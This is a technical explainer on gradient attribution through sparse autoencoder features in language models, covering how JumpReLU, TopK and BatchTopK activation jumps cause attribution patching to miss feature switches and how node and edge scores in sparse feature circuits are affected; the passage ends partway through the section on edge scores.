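# Gradient attribution through sparse autoencoder activations that jump

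## What is gradient attribution over sparse autoencoder features?

Gradient attribution over sparse autoencoder features estimates how much each of a language model's many thousands of internal features contributes to a particular output. A sparse autoencoder first breaks the model's internal state into features that people can often interpret. Attribution patching then estimates every feature's contribution with one backward pass through the model, instead of testing the features one at a time.

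A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, the activation vector, which each layer of the model updates. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Individual entries of an activation vector rarely correspond to anything a person could name. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents far more concepts than the vector has entries. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap, but the overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are present at once.

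### The decomposition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions from examples of activation vectors. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a unit vector. The feature activation $f_i$ is nonnegative, $b$ is an offset that is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, whatever part of $x$ the other terms leave out, so the equation is exact however poor the SAE is. There are many more features than entries in $x$. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many in the SAEs they trained for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, and 8 times as many in those they took from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. On any one token nearly all the $f_i$ are zero, and the features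 with nonzero activations make up the active set.

An SAE's encoder computes a pre-activation $z_i$ for each feature through $z = Wx + c$, where $W$ is a matrix and $c$ is a vector of offsets. (Some SAEs subtract $b$ from $x$ first, which makes no difference to what follows.) An activation rule then turns $z_i$ into the activation $f_i$. Since the encoder and the sum that rebuilds $x$ are both linear, only the activation rule can turn a smooth change in the SAE's input into an abrupt change in its output.

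The table applies each of the four relevant rules to an invented four-feature SAE whose pre-activations on some token are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7.

| Rule | Feature activation $f_i$ | Result for 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(z_i, 0)$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU | $z_i \, H(z_i - \theta_i)$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 (every threshold at 1) |
| TopK | $z_i$ if it is positive and among the token's $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 ($k = 2$) |
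| BatchTopK | $z_i$ if it is positive and among the $nk$ largest in a batch of $n$ tokens, otherwise 0 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 ($k = 2$; the batch has one other token, with 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 0.3) |

In the JumpReLU row, $H$ is the step function, which equals 1 for a positive argument and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_i$ is a positive threshold learned separately for each feature. JumpReLU and TopK give the same result on this token, but they would differ if the third pre-activation rose from 0.4 to 1.1. JumpReLU would then keep three features, because 1.1 exceeds the threshold of 1. TopK would still keep two, because its cutoff is the $k$th largest pre-activation, here 1.2. If the third pre-activation rose above 1.2, TopK would keep the third feature and set the second to zero, even though the second's pre-activation had not changed.

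Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at OpenAI on models up to GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They also apply a ReLU to rule out negative activations, though they report that the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive anyway. In practice, a TopK SAE therefore has exactly $k$ features on for every token, which they thought was probably not ideal. BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens. In the table's example, the first token keeps one feature and the second keeps three. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) found that the number varied widely in their trained SAEs, from one feature for some tokens to more than 80 for others.

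### Why ReLU gave way

The first SAEs for language models used ReLU and were trained with an L1 penalty. An SAE should reconstruct $x$ well with few active features, so the natural penalty is the number of active features. But that number stays constant under small changes, so it gives training no gradient to follow. The L1 penalty replaces it with a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations. This pushes features towards zero, including those that should be active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with an SAE that has one feature and should reconstruct the value 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $(1 - f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE finds the right feature but gives it half the correct activation. This effect is called shrinkage.

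To measure activation shrinkage in trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues froze the directions and the active set, then searched for the activation values that best reconstructed $x$. In ReLU SAEs, these values were larger on average than the encoder's. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and were not biased upward, as expected, since TopK needs no L1 penalty.

A second difficulty with ReLU is false positives. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that a pre-activation is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent, and ReLU lets all of these values through. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them but also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount. A threshold removes the small values and leaves the large ones unchanged, which separates whether a feature is on from how large it is. This separation is the appeal of the newer rules,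 but it also makes them discontinuous, because a feature's activation jumps from zero to its full size when it switches on.

SAEs with activations that jump have by now almost entirely replaced L1-trained SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the L1-trained SAE as mainly a baseline for comparisons. It lists JumpReLU as the activation function in Gemma Scope and its successor for the Gemma 3 models, and TopK as the one in Llama Scope, a collection for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used JumpReLU for the suite they trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider only BatchTopK and JumpReLU because, they say, researchers regard both as state of the art.

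A BatchTopK SAE needs one more step before use, because whether a feature is active on one sentence should not depend on the other sentences in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest positive activation that survives in each of a number of batches and use the average of these minima as a single threshold for all features. The SAE then runs as a JumpReLU SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso convert their SAEs the same way, and the SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also train with BatchTopK and run with a fixed threshold. For attribution, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore usually a JumpReLU SAE whose thresholds are all equal. A TopK SAE differs because its cutoff changes with the input.

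### Activation patching and attribution patching

An SAE identifies which features are active, but not which of them the model relies on for a given output. Finding that out requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model, replaces one component's value with the value it takes on a different prompt, continues the computation, and measures how the output changes.

Marks and colleagues use a pair of prompts that differ only in grammatical number. The clean prompt is "The teacher", the patch prompt is "The teachers", and the quantity of interest is the metric

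$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the next word. One would expect $m$ to be negative on the clean prompt and positive on the other. Now let $a$ be a component of the model, say the activation of a feature that responds to plural nouns. Write $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$ for its values on the two prompts, and $m(a)$ for the metric on the clean prompt when this component has the value $a$. The effect of the component is

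$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}})$$

and a large positive effect means that the feature moves the model from "is" towards "are". When there is only one prompt and no natural counterpart, Marks and colleagues set the component to zero instead, a procedure known as zero ablation. To make a feature patchable at all, they write $x$ inside the running model as the sum given above (splicing), so that each $f_i$ becomes a quantity in the model's own computation. Changing one $f_i$ while the error stays put gives a new $x$, on which the later layers then run.

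The drawback is the cost. Each patch takes a forward pass, that is, a complete run of the model from input to output. With 100 features on at each of 100 tokens, testing a single layer takes 10,000 runs for one prompt. Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut that he had developed while working at the AI company Anthropic. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the model as approximately linear around the run in question, so that the effect of a patch is roughly a slope times a distance:

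$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \times \, (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The formula multiplies the gradient by the patched value minus the clean value. Computing it takes three passes through the model. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every $a_{\text{clean}}$, and a forward pass on the patch prompt gives every $a_{\text{patch}}$. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients when a network trains, then starts from $m$ on the clean run and gives the gradient for all components at once. The gradient for a feature is the gradient with respect to $x$, projected on the direction $v_i$. After that, scoring each further feature takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

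Nanda estimated how much computation attribution patching saves on the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each position in a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, counting a backward pass as two, or about 30,000 times less.

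In the teachers example, suppose the plural feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and the gradient of $m$ with respect to it is 0.3 on the clean run (these numbers are invented). The estimate is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. An actual patch might raise $m$ by only 1.0, because the later layers respond less strongly as the feature grows. The estimate is linear but the model's response is not, so the error tends to grow with the size of the change.

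The patching direction varies between papers, which causes confusion. Nanda patches in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, to find components that are sufficient to restore the right answer. The formula is the same either way, provided the gradient comes from the run that receives the patch.

Nanda found the estimates decent for small components, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole activation vector between layers. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses, by ranking everything by estimated effect and then checking the top of the list with real patches. For that purpose, he argued, missing an important component is much worse than a false alarm, because nobody will go back to check the missed one. Marks and colleagues report that the estimate is accurate for SAE features except in the earliest layers,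 where it is too small, so they used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two values. They found this accuracy with both ReLU SAEs on Pythia-70M and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2, so the newer activation rules do not always make such scores inaccurate.

Marks and colleagues built small circuits for subject-verb agreement by keeping only the features and error terms with large scores. Excluding the early part of each circuit, about 100 of these nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on the task, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma 2's. Circuits built the same way from individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 to account for half of the performance.

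### The problem with a jump

Gradient attribution assumes that a small change in any quantity along the way produces a proportionately small change in the next one. ReLU satisfies this assumption except at zero, where its slope changes abruptly but its output doesn't jump. JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK break it, and Barez and colleagues accordingly class them as not differentiable. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, raising a pre-activation from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the feature activation from 0 to 1.1. Under TopK, an equally small change can replace one active feature with another. Suppose that the plural feature is just below its threshold on "The teacher", and that a feature in an earlier layer, stronger on "The teachers", pushes it over. The earlier feature's entire effect on the plural feature is then to turn it on. A derivative gives the slope on one side of the threshold and leaves out the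 jump, so a score whose gradient runs through the activation rule can be zero for a feature that turns another one on. This is a false negative, the error that Nanda thought was most important for a screening method to avoid.

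## What derivative do JumpReLU and TopK have?

For ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, the derivative of a feature's activation with respect to its pre-activation is 1 while the feature is on and 0 while it is off. These functions differ in where a feature switches on or off and in how far its activation jumps there, but neither can be determined from the derivative at a single point.

### JumpReLU

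A feature with pre-activation $z$ and threshold $\theta$ has activation $f(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$, which has no derivative at the threshold. If $\theta = 1$ and the feature counts as off at $z = 1$, raising $z$ from 1 to 1.01 raises $f$ by 1.01, a ratio of 101. Raising $z$ by only 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,001, and the ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks. Barez and colleagues treat a feature exactly at its threshold as off, while Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, treat it as on. The choice hardly matters, because a pre-activation almost never lands exactly on the threshold. Problems arise instead when a change moves $z$ across the threshold.

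A generalised derivative, which mathematicians call a weak or distributional derivative, does keep track of the jump:

$$f'(z) = H(z-\theta) + \theta\,\delta(z-\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of 1. The formula follows from the product rule. Differentiating the factor $z$ leaves $H(z-\theta)$. Differentiating $H$ gives $z\,\delta(z-\theta)$, which equals $\theta\,\delta(z-\theta)$ because the spike is zero everywhere except at $z = \theta$. The spike has meaning only inside an integral, and integrating $f'$ between two values of $z$ gives the change in $f$. For example, from $z = 0.5$ to $z = 1.5$ with $\theta = 1$, the step term contributes 0.5 and the spike contributes 1, for a total of 1.5, the true change in $f$.

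Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which breaks a calculation into elementary operations, takes the ordinary derivative of each one at the current values, and combines them with the chain rule. JumpReLU consists of a comparison, $H(z-\theta)$, and a multiplication of $z$ by the result. The comparison is constant on either side of the threshold, so its derivative is zero. Only the multiplication contributes, so the result is $H(z-\theta)$ without the spike at the threshold. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) shows the same omission for the step function alone, whose generalised derivative is a Dirac delta while automatic differentiation returns zero.

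Training a JumpReLU SAE requires a gradient for the threshold $\theta$, but the generalised derivative of $z\,H(z-\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$ is only a spike, $-\theta\,\delta(z-\theta)$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the spike with a narrow bump of finite height, but only for the threshold. For the pre-activation $z$, their published code returns 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, with the comment "We don't apply STE to x input". Attribution gradients through the SAE therefore leave out the jump, even though training approximates it for the threshold. The same derivative applies to gated SAEs, which use one set of encoder outputs to decide whether a feature is on and another to set its size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a gated SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE when the two sets share their weights.

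Every effect of an earlier layer on a feature goes through this derivative. Since $z_i = w_i \cdot x + c_i$, where $w_i$ is the $i$th row of the encoder matrix $W$ and $c_i$ is the offset, the gradient of $f_i$ with respect to the activation vector $x$ is $w_i$ if the feature is on and zero if it is off. An inactive feature has zero gradient even if its pre-activation is barely below the threshold.

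### Two functions with the same derivative

The shifted ReLU, $\max(z-1, 0)$, has the same derivative as JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 at every point except $z = 1$. Unlike JumpReLU, it is continuous. The table compares the two over the same change in $z$.

| Change in $z$ | True change, JumpReLU | True change, shifted ReLU | Gradient estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
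| 1.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| 1.5 to 0.9 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 × (−0.6) = −0.6 |

Above the threshold the two functions differ by exactly 1, which their slopes on either side of the threshold don't show. When $z$ rises past the threshold, the estimate is zero for both functions, but the change it misses is three times as large for JumpReLU. When $z$ falls to 0.5, the estimate is off by 0.5 for both, in opposite directions. When $z$ falls only to 0.9, the estimate is off by 0.1 for the shifted ReLU and by 0.9 for JumpReLU.

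Zhu and colleagues derive the shifted ReLU and JumpReLU from one minimisation problem, which explains why JumpReLU has a jump. For a pre-activation $u$, the activation is the $v \ge 0$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-u)^2$ plus a penalty. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda v$, the solution is $v = \max(u - \lambda, 0)$, which is the shifted ReLU. If the penalty is instead a fixed $\lambda$ for any nonzero activation, the solution for positive $u$ is either $v = u$, where the objective equals $\lambda$, or $v = 0$, where it equals $u^2/2$. The first is smaller when $u$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, so the result is JumpReLU with that threshold, which is 1 when $\lambda = 1/2$.

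Signal processing has long used ReLU and JumpReLU under the names soft and hard thresholding. Soft thresholding is continuous because it subtracts the same amount from every activation it keeps, and this is the shrinkage that newer SAEs were designed to avoid. A function that sets small positive values to zero and leaves large ones unchanged must either jump or have a slope above 1 somewhere in between.

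### TopK

Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k*, write TopK as the vector of values multiplied, entry by entry, by a mask of ones and zeros that marks the $k$ largest. Small changes in the values leave the mask constant, so the mask's derivative is zero wherever it exists. The derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $z_i$ is therefore the mask entry, which is 1 for a selected feature and 0 for any other. The derivative of $f_i$ with respect to another feature's pre-activation $z_j$ is 0. When two pre-activations tie for the last of the $k$ places, the derivative is undefined, and an implementation needs an arbitrary rule, such as taking the feature with the lower index.

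Those zero cross-derivatives are odd for a rule under which features compete for places. The competition reappears in the generalised derivative. Let $r_i$ be the $k$th largest pre-activation among all the features other than $i$, or zero if that value is negative. Feature $i$ is on exactly when $z_i$ exceeds $r_i$, so

$$f_i = z_i\,H(z_i - r_i)$$

TopK is therefore a JumpReLU whose threshold the other features set. The difference $z_i - r_i$ is the feature's margin, positive when the feature is on and negative when it is off. It agrees with the definition that Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gives for selected and unselected features separately. For a JumpReLU feature the margin is $z_i - \theta_i$. Differentiating the TopK formula gives

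$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i} = H(z_i - r_i) + r_i\,\delta(z_i - r_i), \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} = -\,r_i\,\delta(z_i - r_i)$$

where the expression on the right holds for the one feature $j$ whose pre-activation currently equals $r_i$. For every other feature the cross-derivative is zero. All the influence that one feature has on another through the selection lies in the spike, and automatic differentiation discards it.

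For example, suppose $k = 1$ and there are two features, A with a pre-activation of 2.0 and B with 1.9 (invented numbers). A is on with an activation of 2.0, and B is off. If A's pre-activation falls by 0.2 to 1.8, B's unchanged pre-activation is now the larger, so B switches on and A switches off. A's activation changes by −2.0 and B's by +1.9, but the gradient estimates of these changes are 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 for A and 0 for B.

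The resulting error in an estimated effect on the output depends on how later layers use the two features. It is small when one feature replaces another with a similar effect, and large when their effects are opposed. Suppose the metric $m$ rises by 1 for each unit of A. If it also rises by 1 for each unit of B, the true effect is −2.0 + 1.9 = −0.1, close to the estimate of −0.2. If $m$ instead falls by 1 for each unit of B, the true effect is −2.0 − 1.9 = −3.9, but the estimate is still −0.2.

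The gradient of a TopK SAE is exact as long as the set of active features doesn't change. Li divides the space of possible pre-activations into regions where the order and signs of all the pre-activations stay the same. Inside a region, the active set is constant and each activation is a linear function of the pre-activations. Crossing a boundary where an active and an inactive feature have equal pre-activations makes one activation jump from zero to the shared value and the other drop from that value to zero. Crossing a boundary where a pre-activation only changes sign causes no jump, because the feature's activation is zero at that boundary.

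Li also gives a safe distance from the boundary. If the $k$th largest pre-activation is positive, the active set cannot change as long as every pre-activation moves by less than that value and by less than half the gap between the $k$th and the next largest. In the example, half the gap is 0.05, so A and B can swap if A falls by 0.06 and B rises by 0.06, even though each feature's own margin is 0.1. Under TopK, a feature's margin is how far its pre-activation must move to switch the feature if the others stay fixed, but an upstream change usually moves many pre-activations at once.

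The example exaggerates how large a typical jump is relative to the strongest feature, because A is both the strongest feature and the nearest to the cutoff. In public TopK SAEs for the small Pythia models, Li found cutoffs of 6 to 15 percent of the largest pre-activation on the same token.

### BatchTopK

While a BatchTopK SAE trains, $r_i$ may belong to a different token in the batch, possibly in an unrelated text. In the two-token batch from the earlier table, the first token had pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7 and the other had 2.5, 2.2, 1.9 and 0.3, with four places to fill. If the 1.9 on the other token fell to 1.1, the feature at 1.2 on the first token would switch on. Its activation would jump by 1.2, but its gradient with respect to the other token's pre-activation would be zero. Attribution loses nothing by missing this term, because the dependence comes from how the batch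 was assembled, not from the language model.

After training, a fixed threshold $\theta$ replaces the batch selection, which removes this dependence. Each feature still has a spike of weight $\theta$ in its generalised derivative, so the height of the threshold determines how much attribution can miss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found much higher thresholds after BatchTopK training than after JumpReLU training. As the number of active features per token increased, the BatchTopK threshold fell and the JumpReLU thresholds rose, so the difference was largest for the sparsest SAEs. SAEs with the same number of active features can therefore have jumps of quite different sizes.

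### Entries, exits and displaced competitors

Three separate errors follow from the missing spike. Let $a$ be a feature's pre-activation before a change and $b$ its pre-activation afterwards.

A missed entry occurs when a feature switches on. Its activation changes by $b$, but the estimated change is zero, so the error is $b$. This error is at least as large as the threshold, however little the pre-activation changed.

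When a feature switches off as its pre-activation falls from $a$ to $b$, the estimate has the right sign but usually the wrong size. The true change is $-a$, but the estimate is $b - a$ because it treats the feature as still on. If $b$ is positive, the estimate is too small in magnitude by $b$, so the shortfall is greatest when $b$ is just below the threshold. For example, if a feature switches off as its pre-activation falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the true change is −1.05 and the estimate is −0.1. If $b$ is zero, the estimate is exact, and if $b$ is negative, the estimate is too large in magnitude.

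For a given pair of prompts, the direction of patching determines which error occurs. With the table's pre-activations of 0.5 and 1.5, taking the gradient where the feature is off gives an error of 1.5, and taking it where the feature is on gives an error of 0.5. The larger error occurs when the feature is off on the clean prompt and on in the patch prompt, which is common because prompt pairs are chosen to switch some feature.

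Features can displace each other only when they compete for a limited number of places. Feature B in the example gained 1.9 without any change in its own pre-activation. A feature can also lose its place this way, as when the third feature in the earlier four-feature example rises past the second. The gradient estimate is zero in both cases.

Repairing this last error takes more information than repairing a missed entry, which can be found from the feature's own pre-activation. Because the encoder is linear, gradients can estimate the change in $z_i$ even for a feature that is off, and comparing $z_i$ plus that change with the threshold would show that the feature should switch on. A displaced competitor's own pre-activation may not change at all, so finding it also requires predicting its rivals' pre-activations and ranking them again.

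### Why a kink does less harm

ReLU's derivative is also undefined at one point, and a gradient estimate is also wrong when a pre-activation crosses it. If $z$ rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the activation rises by 0.01 but the estimate is zero. The activation starts from zero at the kink, so the error can never exceed the distance that $z$ moved. At a jump, the error at the moment of crossing is as large as the threshold, however small the change in $z$.

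Smaller changes cross fewer thresholds, but this does not make the jumps negligible on average. Suppose that a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 is on for 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and that ten other tokens have pre-activations spread evenly within 0.01 below the threshold (invented numbers again). If the feature's pre-activation rises by 0.01 on every token, the 1,000 active tokens gain 0.01 each, or 10 in total. The ten tokens just below the threshold gain about 1 each, or another 10. The gradient predicts a total change of 10, but the true total is 20.

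Halving the change to 0.005 reduces the active tokens' total gain to 5. Five tokens cross instead of ten, and their total gain is about 5, so the gradient still predicts half the true increase. With the shifted ReLU, the crossing tokens would gain a total of only 0.05 at the larger step, when the active tokens gain 10, and about 0.0125 at the smaller step, when the active tokens gain 5. The error from a kink shrinks with the square of the step, but the error from a jump shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the estimate itself does.

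For the same reason, averaging ordinary derivatives over many random inputs does not recover the true average slope of a program with jumps, as *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* notes, citing earlier work. The missing part depends on how many pre-activations lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this quantity during training to adjust the thresholds.

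Measurements on trained SAEs show the same contrast. Li took pairs of SAEs from neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, set one active feature of the earlier SAE to zero, and recorded how the activations in the later SAE changed. In the one pair of ReLU SAEs, this switched at least one later feature on or off in 69 percent of cases. In those cases, the features that switched accounted for an average of only 5 percent of the change, measured as the sum of squared changes in activation. In the five pairs of public TopK SAEs, the features that switched accounted for 73 to 84 percent.

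## Which scores in a sparse feature circuit pass through the jump?

A sparse feature circuit is a graph of the SAE features that matter for some behaviour of a model. Each feature has a node score, and each connection between two features has an edge score. Edge scores pass through the jump, but node scores do not. A feature that is inactive on the clean prompt and active on the patch prompt can therefore have a large node score while every edge into it has a score of zero.

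### Building the graph

In each layer, Marks and colleagues use one SAE to decompose the output of the attention heads, one for the output of the MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately), and one for the residual stream (the activation vector that leaves the layer). Each feature at each token position is a node. Each SAE also has an error node at each position, which holds a vector instead of a single number.

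"Sparse Feature Circuits" scores every node with gradients, averages the scores over many prompt pairs, and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. It then scores the edges and applies a lower threshold to them. In Pythia-70M's circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have", the node threshold is 0.1 and the edge threshold is 0.01. A node that passes the node threshold stays in the graph even if none of its edges passes the edge threshold.

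### Splicing in the SAE

For the splice, let $x$ be the activation vector that the model computes at some point and $x'$ the vector that later layers receive. Marks and colleagues replace $x$ with

$$x' = \hat{x} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i v_i + b, \qquad \varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. Since $x'$ equals $x$, the model's output doesn't change. The backward pass, however, now gives the gradient of the metric $m$ with respect to each $f_i$ and to $\varepsilon$.

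Without a stop-gradient on the error $\varepsilon$, the gradient for every feature is zero. The software computes $\varepsilon$ as $x - \hat{x}$, so $x'$ is $\hat{x} + x - \hat{x}$, and a small increase in $f_i$ adds a multiple of $v_i$ to the reconstruction and subtracts the same amount from the error. Marks and colleagues prevent this cancellation with the stop-gradient, which makes the backward pass treat $\varepsilon$ as a constant. Changing $f_i$ then changes $x'$ along $v_i$, as it does in an actual patch, where the error keeps its value.

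The stop-gradient causes a problem for earlier layers. Their gradients have to travel back from $x'$ to $x$, and with the error held constant the only remaining route runs through the SAE's decoder, activation rule and encoder. Along that route, a small change in $x$ is multiplied by the SAE's Jacobian, the matrix

$$J = \sum_{i \text{ on}} v_i w_i^{\top}$$

where $w_i$ is again the encoder row of feature $i$. The sum contains only active features because the activation rule's derivative is zero for the others. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues chose SAEs with about 100 active features per token, while the model's activation vectors have more than 2,000 entries. The gradient that reached earlier layers would therefore be a combination of only about 100 encoder rows.

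They use a pass-through gradient, which overwrites the gradient at $x$ with the gradient at $x'$ during the backward pass, as if the SAE were not there. This is exact because $x'$ equals $x$ for every $x$, so the derivative of $x'$ with respect to $x$ is the identity matrix $I$. It stays exact when a feature switches on, because the reconstruction and the recomputed error jump by the same amount in opposite directions. A straight-through estimator, by contrast, uses an invented derivative where the true one is zero or undefined.

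### Node scores

The metric depends on $f_i$ only through $x'$, and $x'$ is linear in $f_i$. Writing $g$ for the gradient of $m$ with respect to $x'$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = g \cdot v_i$$

The activation rule does not appear in this formula because the SAE applies it earlier, when computing $f_i$ from the pre-activation $z_i$, and a node score concerns only what happens after that step. Both $g$ and $v_i$ are defined whether the feature is on or off, so an inactive feature also has a gradient.

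The plural feature from the earlier example has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers". In a model with only two entries per activation vector, with invented values $g = (0.1, 0.3)$ and $v_i = (0.6, 0.8)$, the gradient for the feature is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.3, and its node score is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The score includes the full change in activation, including the jump, because both activations come from forward passes. The gradient therefore does not need to account for the jump.

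Integrated gradients, which Marks and colleagues use for their circuits, do not bring the jump back into node scores. They average the gradient over ten values of $f_i$ between 4 and 0. Some of these may lie below the feature's threshold, values the SAE would never output, but the later layers have no discontinuity at the threshold.

An early feature's gradient also travels back past all the later SAEs. The pass-through gradient skips them, so the feature's node score doesn't cross their jumps either. The published description doesn't specify whether the other SAEs stay in the model while Marks and colleagues interpolate the features of one. Their presence makes no difference if each of them recomputes its error on every run and uses the pass-through gradient, because it then changes neither the model's values nor its gradients. It would matter if they kept their errors from the clean run,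 because a later feature that switched on during the interpolation would then add a jump to the vector with no opposite jump in the error.

Node scores still contain the error from treating the later layers as linear. This error tends to be larger for a JumpReLU feature that switches on, because its activation changes by at least its threshold. Correcting the derivative of the activation function would not remove this error.

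### Other ways of splicing

Another splice avoids the cancellation by putting the stop-gradient on the reconstruction instead of the error:

$$x' = x + \hat{x} - \text{sg}(\hat{x})$$

Here $\text{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient. The two copies of $\hat{x}$ cancel in the forward pass, so $x'$ again equals $x$. In the backward pass only the second copy is constant, so each feature gets the correct gradient $g \cdot v_i$. But earlier layers now receive gradient both directly through $x$ and through the SAE.

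One can also run the model without the SAEs, store $x$ and the gradient $g$ at each layer, and compute $g \cdot v_i$ afterwards. Marks and colleagues mention this alternative but do not use it.

The table compares the gradients under each method. The last two columns give an invented example in which every activation vector is a single number and the rest of the model passes it on unchanged. A node comes before three SAEs, each with one feature whose encoder weight and direction are both 1. The correct gradient for the node is 1.

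| Vector passed to later layers | Gradient for feature $i$ | Gradient for earlier layers | Three SAEs, all features on | Three SAEs, one feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$, no stop-gradient | 0 | $g$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\hat{x} + \text{sg}(x - \hat{x})$ | $g \cdot v_i$ | $gJ$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\hat{x} + \text{sg}(x - \hat{x})$ with pass-through | $g \cdot v_i$ | $g$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x + \hat{x} - \text{sg}(\hat{x})$ | $g \cdot v_i$ | $g + gJ$ | 8 | 4 |
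| $x$, with no SAE in the model | $g \cdot v_i$, computed separately | $g$ | 1 | 1 |

With a stop-gradient on the error and no pass-through, the node scores of earlier features depend on the activation rules of later SAEs. A single inactive feature blocks the gradient in the example, but in a real SAE, inactive features block only part of it. Another part is lost because the SAE doesn't reconstruct its input perfectly.

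The splice $x + \hat{x} - \text{sg}(\hat{x})$ has the opposite effect. In the example, $J$ is 1 when the feature is active, so the splice doubles the gradient, and three SAEs multiply it by 8. A real SAE's Jacobian is close to the identity only for changes that its active features reconstruct well, so the gradient would not double in every direction. Scores for features in early layers would still tend to be too large, because more SAEs come after them, and the excess would depend on which later features were active.

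*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses this splice safely because the model contains only one SAE at a time. The study compares ordinary GPT-2 Small with a version trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, and counts the features behind each version's choice between two names in a sentence. It uses a BatchTopK SAE on the residual stream entering block 8. The extra term $gJ$ reaches only the layers before that block, where the study computes no feature scores, so the gradients for the SAE's own features are the same as those from Marks and colleagues' method.

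### Edge scores

An edge score estimates how much an earlier node $u$ affects the output through a later node $d$. To define the exact effect, Marks and colleagues set $u$ to its value on the patch prompt, keep every node between $u$ and $d$ at its clean value, and compute the value $d$ would then take. The effect is the change in $m$ when $d$ is set to that value on the clean prompt.

Computing this exactly for every pair would take too many runs, so they estimate it from derivatives on the clean run:

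$$\text{edge}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

The first factor is the gradient that also appears in the node score of $d$. The middle factor is the derivative of $d$ with respect to $u$, with stop-gradients on all the nodes in between, so that only the direct effect of $u$ on $d$ remains. When both nodes are features, the middle factor is

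$$\frac{\partial f_d}{\partial f_u} = s_d \; (w_d \cdot P v_u)$$

Here $P$ is the matrix that converts a small change in the vector written by $u$'s SAE into the change in the vector entering $d$'s SAE. The product in brackets is the change in $d$'s pre-activation per unit of $u$. The factor $s_d$ is the derivative of $d$'s activation rule, which is 1 if $d$ is on in the clean run and 0 if it is off.

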